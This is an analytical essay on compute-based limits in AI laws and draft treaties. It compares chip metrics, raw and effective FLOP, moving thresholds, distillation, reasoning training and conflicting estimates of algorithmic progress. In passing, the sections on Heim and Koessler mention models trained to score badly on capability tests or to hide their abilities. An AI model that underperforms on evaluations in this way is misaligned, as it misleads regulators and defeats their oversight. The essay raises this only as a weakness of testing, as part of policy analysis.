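The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that they "do not pose the same national security threat". TPP can't distinguish recommender systems from training an advanced model, because both can run on the same chips.

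### H100-equivalents in a draft treaty

Treaty drafters have adapted this approach by using a familiar chip as the reference. MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. It defines that amount as 15,824 trillion operations per second or a TPP of 253,184, and adds a test based on memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

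An inspector converts another chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its TPP by 15,824. An A100 counts as 0.32, so the limit allows 50 of them. A chip with a TPP of 21,000 counts as 1.33, so the limit allows 12. Stating the limit in TPP is safer than stating it in operations per second, which doesn't specify the bit length of the numbers. Eight H100s working with 8-bit numbers would reach 15,824 trillion operations per second, although their combined TPP is only half the limit.

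This is the closest thing in AI policy to the effective kilogram. The reference chip corresponds to plutonium, and the 16-chip limit is like the one-effective-kilogram threshold above which a laboratory becomes a facility with heavier duties. It also applies to equipment that stays in place and that inspectors can count.

Scher and colleagues leave their training limits unweighted (10²² FLOP for approval, 10²⁴ for prohibition), and add a ceiling of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. The chip limit supports the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their top 16-bit speed take about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP but four years to reach 10²⁴. A group that stayed under the chip limit could therefore carry out a small unapproved run fairly easily, but a prohibited one would take years.

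The chip limit needs a hardware weight. Without one, a limit of sixteen chips would soon be worthless, because manufacturers would build more powerful chips. The benefit of a hardware weight for the training limits is less clear.

### Whether better hardware makes an operation more hazardous

Heim and Koessler argue that faster and cheaper chips let a developer buy more operations for the same money but don't change the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP should produce much the same model on new chips as on old ones, only sooner and at lower cost. Similarly, a better centrifuge lowers the cost of enriching uranium to 20%, but doesn't bring that uranium any closer to being a weapon.

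This is why they criticise the EU's AI Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for amending its compute threshold, which they think might reflect a misunderstanding. In their view, hardware matters instead because cheaper chips let more developers afford a run that crosses the threshold. Regulators might then raise the threshold to spare smaller companies and keep their own workload manageable, but they would be accepting more risk. The Wassenaar states made roughly this trade each time they raised the APP limit.

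The argument is right about what a single training run produces, but cheaper chips add to the hazard in other ways. They let the owner of a finished model run more copies of it, or run it faster, and ten thousand copies could do more damage than ten. If more developers can afford dangerous runs, someone is also more likely to carry one out. These are good reasons to limit chips or monitor their use, but they don't justify giving an operation on a new chip more weight than the same operation on an old one, because the extra copies could run on different chips from those that trained the model.

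If Heim and Koessler are right, a limit on training compute should leave out most hardware weights. A multiplication of two 16-bit numbers contributes the same to training whether an A100 or an H100 does it. The APP weights of 0.9 and 0.3 would also be unnecessary, because they adjust for processors that fall short of their theoretical speed, and a count of the operations a run actually uses needs no such adjustment.

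### What a 4-bit operation is worth

The length of the numbers is different, because it affects how precise each operation is. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so 4-bit arithmetic involves much more rounding. If the rounding slowed learning, a developer would need more 4-bit operations to train the same model, and a plain count of operations would exaggerate what the run had achieved. Heim and Koessler don't address this. They prefer the term "operations" to "FLOP" so that their definition would still work if developers moved to other kinds of arithmetic.

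Someone could measure the right weight for a 4-bit operation by training the same model twice, once with 4-bit numbers and once with 16-bit numbers. If the 4-bit run took 1.25 times as many operations to reach the same loss, a 4-bit operation would count as 0.8 of a 16-bit one.

Developers' results so far suggest that the penalty can be small. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic in training its V3 model, and in smaller trials the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. Nvidia has trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in a 4-bit format, and the model's test scores nearly matched those from 8-bit training. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate what training runs cost.

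Using the TPP weights in a treaty's training limit would therefore be a serious mistake, because they count a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, a developer could switch to 4-bit numbers and perform 4 × 10²⁵. At a true value of 0.8 each, those would be equivalent to 3.2 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations, more than three times what the parties had meant to allow. TPP works for comparing chips because it cancels out the extra speed a chip gains from shorter numbers, but the parties would want a training limit to count that speed.

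A measured weight would avoid this mistake but bring back the problem a hardware unit was supposed to solve, because the weight would depend partly on algorithmic efficiency. DeepSeek and Nvidia both used software techniques to make short numbers work, such as rescaling small blocks of numbers separately and keeping the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. As these techniques improve, a 4-bit operation on the same chip becomes more valuable, so nobody can read its weight off a data sheet.

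The simplest rule is to count every training operation as one, however many bits its numbers have. Shorter numbers would hardly make an operation more useful, so any error would make the rule too strict. In the 4-bit example, a developer who performed 10²⁵ operations would have done the work of only 8 × 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits. An error of that size would harm a treaty much less than a threefold loophole.

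## The case for counting raw operations and changing the limit

The EU's AI Act and three US state laws already set limits on training compute that count every operation equally, regardless of the chip, number format or training method. Supporters of this approach accept that a raw count doesn't show how dangerous a particular model is. They want regulators to use the count to choose which models to examine, test those models directly, and change the limit when it no longer identifies the models that need examining.

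### The limits now in law

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But the developer can try to show that a model above the limit poses no such risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the limit does. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the best approach for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

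Some companies want a higher limit. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, criticised the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, for failing to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The amendments were in force by late July 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They kept the original timetable for the duties on the largest models (National Law Review), and the 10²⁵ figure appears to be unchanged.

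The American laws all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and add a revenue test: California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Any developer above 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
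|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same, but report incidents within 72 hours | The same, and file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
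| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The same, but report incidents within 72 hours | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; from 2028, publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year |

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Legislators dropped the cost test when they brought the bill into line with California's law.

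All three states count "integer or floating-point operations", so multiplying two 4-bit integers counts as much as multiplying two 64-bit numbers. The phrase and the figure appeared in Executive Order 14110, which the US issued in October 2023 and later rescinded.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will also advise the legislature every year on whether to update the state's definition. Effective compute would do badly on three criteria the department must consider: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether an outsider can verify the answer.

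### Why a crude measure might be good enough

Heim and Koessler give two reasons for using training compute besides the ease of estimating and checking it. First, a compute limit is hard to evade, because a developer who keeps the same method and cuts the compute will get a weaker model. A developer could much more easily train a model to score badly on a test without making it any less capable. Second, runs that use more compute cost more. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million by their estimate, and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high limit spares most universities and small firms.

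They acknowledge that compute is only loosely connected to harm. Compute is linked to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Each link is imperfect, and the last also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse, such as notification and testing, while heavier restrictions should wait for the test results. A regulator could still demand tight security as soon as a model crosses the limit, provided that the developer can relax it if the model proves safe. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then does a full risk assessment.

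This supports some parts of the draft treaties better than others. Under a licensing rule like those in Miotti's and Aguirre's drafts, an authority can correct a false alarm by granting the licence. The bans at 10²⁷ in the same drafts don't allow for such a correction. Heim and Koessler generally don't want compute alone to determine what a developer must do, though they make an exception for limits high enough to affect only a few rich organisations. A ban at 10²⁷ might qualify for that exception today, but probably not for long.

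### Their objections to effective compute

How useful effective compute is depends on the performance test used to calculate it. Loss gives a smooth measure that is fairly hard to manipulate, but Heim and Koessler think it tracks risk no better than raw compute does. Testing models on a set of dangerous tasks gives a measure closer to what regulators care about, but scores can jump suddenly and a developer can train a model to hide its abilities. Heim and Koessler also worry that a number combining compute and capability would look like a complete measure of risk, so regulators might skip the risk assessment.

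The same model can also have several effective-compute values. Fine-tuning and better prompts both raise its score, so a regulator has to decide when to test and which techniques to allow. An outsider checking the result may need to see the developer's trade secrets, and publishing the figures could show competitors how good the developer's methods are.

Heim and Koessler conclude that effective compute suits companies' internal policies and that regulators should not use it for now. They leave open the possibility that a standard "basket of benchmarks" could one day make effective compute a sort of "GDP per capita" for AI performance.

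Small trial runs could give each method a rough weight before training, which weakens the objection that nobody can measure effective compute in advance. The trials would not protect trade secrets, though, because the developer would have to hand over the method itself.

### When a weight is only a lower limit

There is a simpler argument for raw counts, and it needs no view about how well anyone can measure efficiency. Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10²⁵ effective FLOP, and every developer's method is three times as efficient as the reference method. A run needs a licence if

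training compute × 3 > 10²⁵

which is the same as

training compute > 3.3 × 10²⁴

The parties could delete the weight, lower the raw limit to 3.3 × 10²⁴ and license exactly the same runs. A weight changes the outcome only if developers differ from one another. Take two developers, first with equally good methods and then with different ones:

| Developer | Planned run | Efficiency factor | Effective compute | Licence at 10²⁵ effective FLOP? | Licence at 3.3 × 10²⁴ raw FLOP? |
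|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, same methods | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| B, same methods | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| A, better method | 2 × 10²⁴ | 6 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| B, worse method | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes |

When the methods differ, the raw limit misclassifies both developers. The parties could correct the error for A by setting the raw limit for the best method anyone has. At 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, A needs a licence, but so does B, whose model is not powerful enough to warrant one. If getting a licence takes B a few weeks of testing, that delay may be acceptable because nobody's methods have to be inspected, but if the limit is a ban, B loses its model for no good reason.

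A weight's usefulness depends on how much developers' methods differ at any one time, rather than on how fast the whole field improves. Nuclear inspectors could not have replaced their weights with a lower limit, because they have to count different materials at the same time, and a kilogram of plutonium counts for ten thousand times as much as a kilogram of natural uranium. Leading AI developers hire one another's staff and read much of the same research, so their methods probably differ by far less than that. A developer that made a large advance in secret could be an exception, but it would also have a strong reason to hide the advance from the treaty's inspectors, who then could not include it in the weight.

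If one class of models clearly differs from the rest, the parties can also give it a separate raw limit. Executive Order 14110 set a limit of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general limit. This had the same effect as weighting each operation in such a run by 1,000. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the lower limit made sense, because there was little research on how biological models improve with compute. Specialised biological tools also need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a low limit could cover many laboratories.

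### Limits that move by themselves

A treaty could state how its limit will change, so that the parties don't have to renegotiate it whenever methods improve. One option is a schedule that cuts the limit to a third of its previous value every year. This has the same effect as a uniform weight, but nobody has to measure a training method, and developers know the limit years ahead.

The parties would still have to guess how fast methods will improve. Over four years, the schedule would cut the limit by a factor of 81. If methods only doubled in efficiency each year, the limit would end up about five times stricter than intended. If they improved fivefold each year, it would end up almost eight times too loose.

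A limit can also follow the largest training run, for instance by staying at a tenth of its compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, favour something like this in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study for the European Commission's research centre. They argue that regulators should use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than try to tie the limit to one level of capability. They wanted the EU to review its limit twice a year and to raise it to 10²⁶, because 10²⁵ already caught older models that were probably harmless.

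These two kinds of limit move in opposite directions. The next table assumes that the largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP when the parties sign, and that each year the largest run grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient.

| Time since signing | Fixed limit | Limit cut to a third each year | Limit at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
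| 2 years | 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 years | 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Effective compute allowed without a licence after 4 years | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |

A limit that follows the largest run suits a regulator with a small staff who wants to know what is coming next. It would be a poor way to hold capabilities down, because every record-breaking run would raise the limit for everyone else. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, and a government might keep its own runs secret. Erben and colleagues suggest following the general growth trend instead, which is less sensitive to any single run.

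### The dilemma of small developers

Heim and Koessler concede that as methods improve, regulators face a problem whether they lower the limit or keep it unchanged. If they lower it to keep track of capability, it will cover start-ups and universities that can hardly afford the paperwork, and regulators may not have the staff to examine everyone. If they keep it unchanged, increasingly capable models will escape scrutiny.

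Under the schedule above, the limit would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years and 1.2 × 10²³ after four. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler give, runs of those sizes would cost about $780,000 and $86,000. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would bring the $86,000 down to roughly $23,000 after four years. By then a graduate student with a grant could pay for a run at the limit, and an international authority could not license every such run.

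Effective compute has the same problem. If methods improve equally everywhere, a fixed limit in effective FLOP is equivalent to a falling limit in raw FLOP, so both apply to the same graduate students.

Heim and Koessler suggest lowering the limit more slowly than methods improve, or even raising it. They argue that the limit might have to fall at most as fast as methods improve, because society may learn to cope with models of a given capability. For example, AI that finds flaws in software may help defenders more than attackers. This seems too optimistic. They also say that malicious users could become more numerous or more capable, in which case the limit would have to fall faster.

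Even a fixed limit will cover more developers as compute gets cheaper. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The revenue test in the American laws keeps the heaviest duties off small companies, but it doesn't make their models safer. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may eventually pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law.

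### Work that the count can miss

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argued that developers increasingly use compute in ways that a simple total leaves out. A common example is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

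Suppose a teacher has 400 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens, while its student has 40 billion parameters and learns from one trillion. The total depends heavily on what the rules include:

| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | No |
| The student's training and the teacher's work during it | 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
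| Both of these and the teacher's own training | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

The largest total is about a hundred times the smallest. If a treaty weighted methods perfectly but left this question open, the remaining error could still be larger than the error the weights had corrected.

Some regulators have written rules for distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a distilled model counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it did, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). New York's original bill also covered distillation, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, but the definition in the amended Act doesn't mention it. A company that distilled somebody else's model could therefore stay well under New York's limit.

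Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the model's parameters. For a fixed teacher, that includes the compute it uses during the student's training but not the compute used to train the teacher itself, so their rule gives the middle total. They would leave out the compute used to generate artificial training data, because developers can reuse such data in many runs and an auditor can't easily tell where a text came from. The AI Act, by contrast, lists this compute as something to include. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, the main training run. Leaving out that much would still be a small error for a limit stated to the nearest power of ten.

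Reasoning training is harder to deal with. It is a later stage in which a model practises solving problems and learns from the results. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. In Epoch's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. Spending that extra compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

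In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute. The later stages of any language model that they knew of had then taken at most 14% as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero soon used about a fifth as much for reasoning training as for pre-training, and its score in a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. This undermines their advice, and the EU and the three states were right to include the later stages. But a raw count still gives an operation in reasoning training the same weight as any other, although it may improve the model many times more.

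The parties could give each stage of training its own weight, but Epoch AI says that researchers poorly understand how much each stage contributes and how the stages affect one another. It adds that regulators could have managed by updating their limits if only pre-training methods were improving, but that simple updates are probably no longer enough. A regulator can allow for some of this with a safety margin. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the limit about ten times lower than current models would justify, to allow for improvements that nobody has invented yet.

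Some capability comes from computation after training. A model can answer better if it has more time to think or can use a web browser and programming tools. Neither a raw count of training compute nor one weighted by efficiency captures these gains. Testing the finished system with its tools does, and supporters of raw counts want this done once a model crosses the limit.

### Testing models or regulating companies instead

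Heim and Koessler consider tests for dangerous abilities a better guide to risk than compute, but they doubt that tests can replace compute as the first filter. A test comes too late for a treaty that needs to stop the training run itself. Thorough tests are expensive, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Somebody also has to decide which of the many models to test.

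A bigger weakness of the two-step approach is that nobody tests a dangerous model that stays below the limit, whereas tests can clear a harmless one that crosses it. The EU addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty that relied on raw FLOP would need something similar, perhaps a right to demand tests when a model performs much better than expected from its declared compute.

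Other proposals would regulate the developer. Epoch AI suggests rules for whole organisations, which would avoid arguments about which operations belong to which model. The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill of July 2026, would set duties by the size of the developer, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The AI Futures Project's plan would also regulate developers, by limiting the share of compute that a company uses to make models more capable.

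Company rules fit domestic law better than they fit a treaty. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no customers could train a model well above 10²⁶ FLOP and still fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. A military laboratory has no revenue, yet it is the kind of developer a rival government would most want the treaty to cover. The parties would have to measure something physical there, such as how many chips the laboratory has or how many operations it runs on them.

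## Whether algorithmic gains can be turned into one conversion factor

A training method's efficiency factor depends on the reference method, the score that both methods must reach and the size of the runs. It therefore has no fixed value, unlike uranium's enrichment, which is the same in a gram as in a tonne and does not change from year to year.

That would be harmless if every reasonable choice gave roughly the same factor. So far, reasonable choices have given very different ones.

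### The early estimates

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as their reference. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They trained newer networks until each matched that accuracy, and counted the operations used. The most efficient, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. The compute needed to match AlexNet therefore halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

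The 44-fold gain depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the newer networks learn, which often raised those networks' measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

The target score can matter far more. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to label 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. The compute needed to label 88% correctly halved every 0.67 months, which would be a 250,000-fold improvement in a year. The second figure is not credible, but both came from the same method.

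For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's size, training data and loss on standard texts, and fitted a formula of this form:

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters and effective data are the real quantities, each multiplied by its own factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times data, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten most predictive versions of the formula widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

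### What that uncertainty does to one run

Suppose a treaty sets its limit at 10²⁵ effective FLOP and fixes its reference method on the day of signing. Three years later, a developer plans a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with up-to-date methods. With the interval rounded to 5 to 14 months, the run could count as any of these:

| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency factor after three years | Effective compute of the run | Needs a licence? |
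|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2^(36/14) ≈ 6 | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 8 months | 2^(36/8) ≈ 23 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 5 months | 2^(36/5) ≈ 147 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes, at 15 times the limit |

The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, although everyone agrees on the number of operations. The gap is only about threefold after one year, but it grows because an error in the rate compounds over time.

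The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are, so a regression can attribute a gain to the wrong cause.

β, which describes how quickly loss falls as data increase, was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the regression. If the regression's β is too low, it understates the value of extra data and overstates the value of better methods. By Whitfill's first-pass calculation, the rate of progress could be overstated ninefold. If the whole estimate were overstated by that much, compute needs would halve every six years instead of every eight months. He stresses that the two values of β could differ for other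 reasons, and that the rate of progress could instead be understated.

### Newer estimates disagree more

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, become too easy within a few years, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They estimated how much capability rises with compute alone from families of Meta's Llama models that shared a training recipe. They then attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods:

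yearly reduction in compute needed = e^(Δb ÷ k)

Here Δb is the capability gained each year at fixed compute, and k is the capability gained when compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a sixfold reduction each year in the compute needed for a given capability. Because k is inside the exponent, small changes in it change the estimate a lot. The estimated reduction was fourfold using the Llama 2 family alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1.

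MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports faster progress still. Its author, Aaron Scher, looked for the model that reached each level of a capability index with the least compute, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

The individual estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* differ widely. Progress was 30,000-fold a year at an index score of 45 and twofold at a score of 50, though Scher gave the second figure no weight because it relied on just two models. One commenter said the spread showed that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that it showed only that nobody should trust any particular number, and said he expected 20-fold progress a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

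Controlled experiments have produced much lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues switched individual improvements on and off in small language models, added some estimates from other papers and extrapolated to larger runs. They could account for a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. In September 2026, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year.

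In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviews most of this evidence and calls it "pretty shoddy". His best guess is that algorithmic gains are tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his estimate might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly reduction in compute needed | If it continued for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
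| Patel and Han | Small controlled experiments | 1.57× | 4× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers matched to AlexNet | 1.7× | 5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss of 231 language models | 2.7× | 20× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× | 216× |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 1,000× |
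| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16× to 60× | 4,100× to 216,000× |

Some of this disagreement is error, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things. Scher's figure includes models trained with little compute that learned from the output of models trained with much more, while the controlled experiments don't include this kind of learning. A treaty drafter would have to decide which kind of progress the treaty means before estimating its rate.

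### The factor depends on the size of the run

A single factor assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. To see when that holds, suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is a ÷ C^p for the reference method and b ÷ C^q for the new one, where C is compute. Setting the two losses equal gives

efficiency factor = constant × C^(q/p − 1)

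where C is now the compute used with the new method. If the two exponents are equal, the factor is the same at every scale. If q is 20% larger than p, the factor grows as C^0.2.

In the earlier example, a developer measured a factor of 9 in a small trial and planned a run 3,000 times larger. Since 3,000^0.2 is about 5, the true factor would be about 45. The run would count as 1.3 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP instead of 2.7 × 10²⁵.

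The main evidence that this happens comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They compared the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers was a factor of 352.

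Gundlach and colleagues also tested changes to the optimiser, the learning schedule and several components of the network. These other improvements seemed to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data made up 88% of the total gain the researchers could explain.

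This makes the choice of reference method important. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models that all use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency factor grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the runs get larger, but stays at two when measured against ordinary transformers. If a treaty used an LSTM as its reference, a developer's weight would therefore rise every year as its runs grew, even if it never changed its method.

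The parties could avoid most of that by choosing a recent transformer. In these experiments, transformers with and without the improvements made after 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent, so a factor measured in a small trial might hold reasonably well in a large run. It would stop holding when somebody found a design that scaled better, which is when the parties would most need an accurate factor.

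The extrapolation may not hold, because the largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, and a limit of 10²⁵ is ten million times higher. But practitioners describe a similar problem. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A trial can therefore give a factor that is too high as well as one that is too low.

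Forecasters often multiply the gains together anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms into one growth rate for effective compute, which it puts at about tenfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does something similar but notes that this requires algorithmic progress to be "scale-free", and cites Gundlach and colleagues as evidence that it isn't. A forecaster can state that assumption and carry on, but a developer just above a treaty's limit would dispute it.

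### The factor depends on the test

Loss is a smooth measure, but it depends on the test text, which is a problem when developers change their training data. Patel and Han therefore could not use loss on a fixed dataset, so they scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Data cannot be left out. In Patel and Han's largest runs, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better model recipes only 3.7-fold. A treaty that weighted algorithms but ignored data would miss most of that gain. (They think data may matter less in very large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.)

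One of their datasets, the Pile, includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. Models trained on it scored much lower than models trained on an older set of ordinary web pages. The benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in plain English, so they probably measured little of what a model learned from code or patents. If a treaty used benchmarks like these, a developer who trained mainly on code or biology could receive a low weight and still build a model with dangerous skills.

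The conversion factor also differs between ordinary benchmarks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It found that progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and an 11-fold increase on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

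Combining many tests should help. The scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, is close to the "basket of benchmarks" that Heim and Koessler hoped for. But averaging hides differences that a regulator might care about. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led the software engineering version of the index by 167 to 164.

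*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates from Epoch's work that 2.7 times as much compute adds about 6.5 points. If that rate applies to both indexes, Astra's overall lead is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute, and Fable's lead in software to about 1.6 times. Which company has more effective compute depends on the test, but for these two models the tests differ by only about a factor of two. The difference would be much larger for a specialised model.

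### Whether effective FLOP add up

An inspector can add effective kilograms because the weight given to each kilogram of material doesn't depend on what else is on the site. Another kilogram of plutonium raises a store's total by one, whether it already held 2 kg or 200 kg. Effective FLOP would work the same way only if the weight given to each operation didn't depend on the rest of the model's training.

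Reasoning training is a good test of whether one conversion factor can cover algorithmic gains. Ho and Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) plots the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute and finds the point on the curve that matches o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of hard science questions, o1 performed as if GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from, had received nine times as much pretraining compute. OpenAI most likely used less than 20% more compute to achieve this gain.

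If the extra compute was exactly 20% of the original training compute, it produced a gain worth eight times the original training, so each extra operation was worth 40 pretraining operations. Reasoning models were essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, so the same operations were worth nothing there. For one pair of Anthropic's models, Ho and Berg attributed roughly half the gain to longer thinking when answering rather than to the training.

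Suppose the treaty gave reasoning operations a weight of 40 and added them to pretraining operations with a weight of one. Now take two developers who each spend 10²⁴ FLOP on reasoning training, one starting from a large model and one from a small one. Assume that this training has the effect of multiplying the original compute by nine in both cases:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
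| Pretraining | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Reasoning training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Effective compute by adding weighted stages | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
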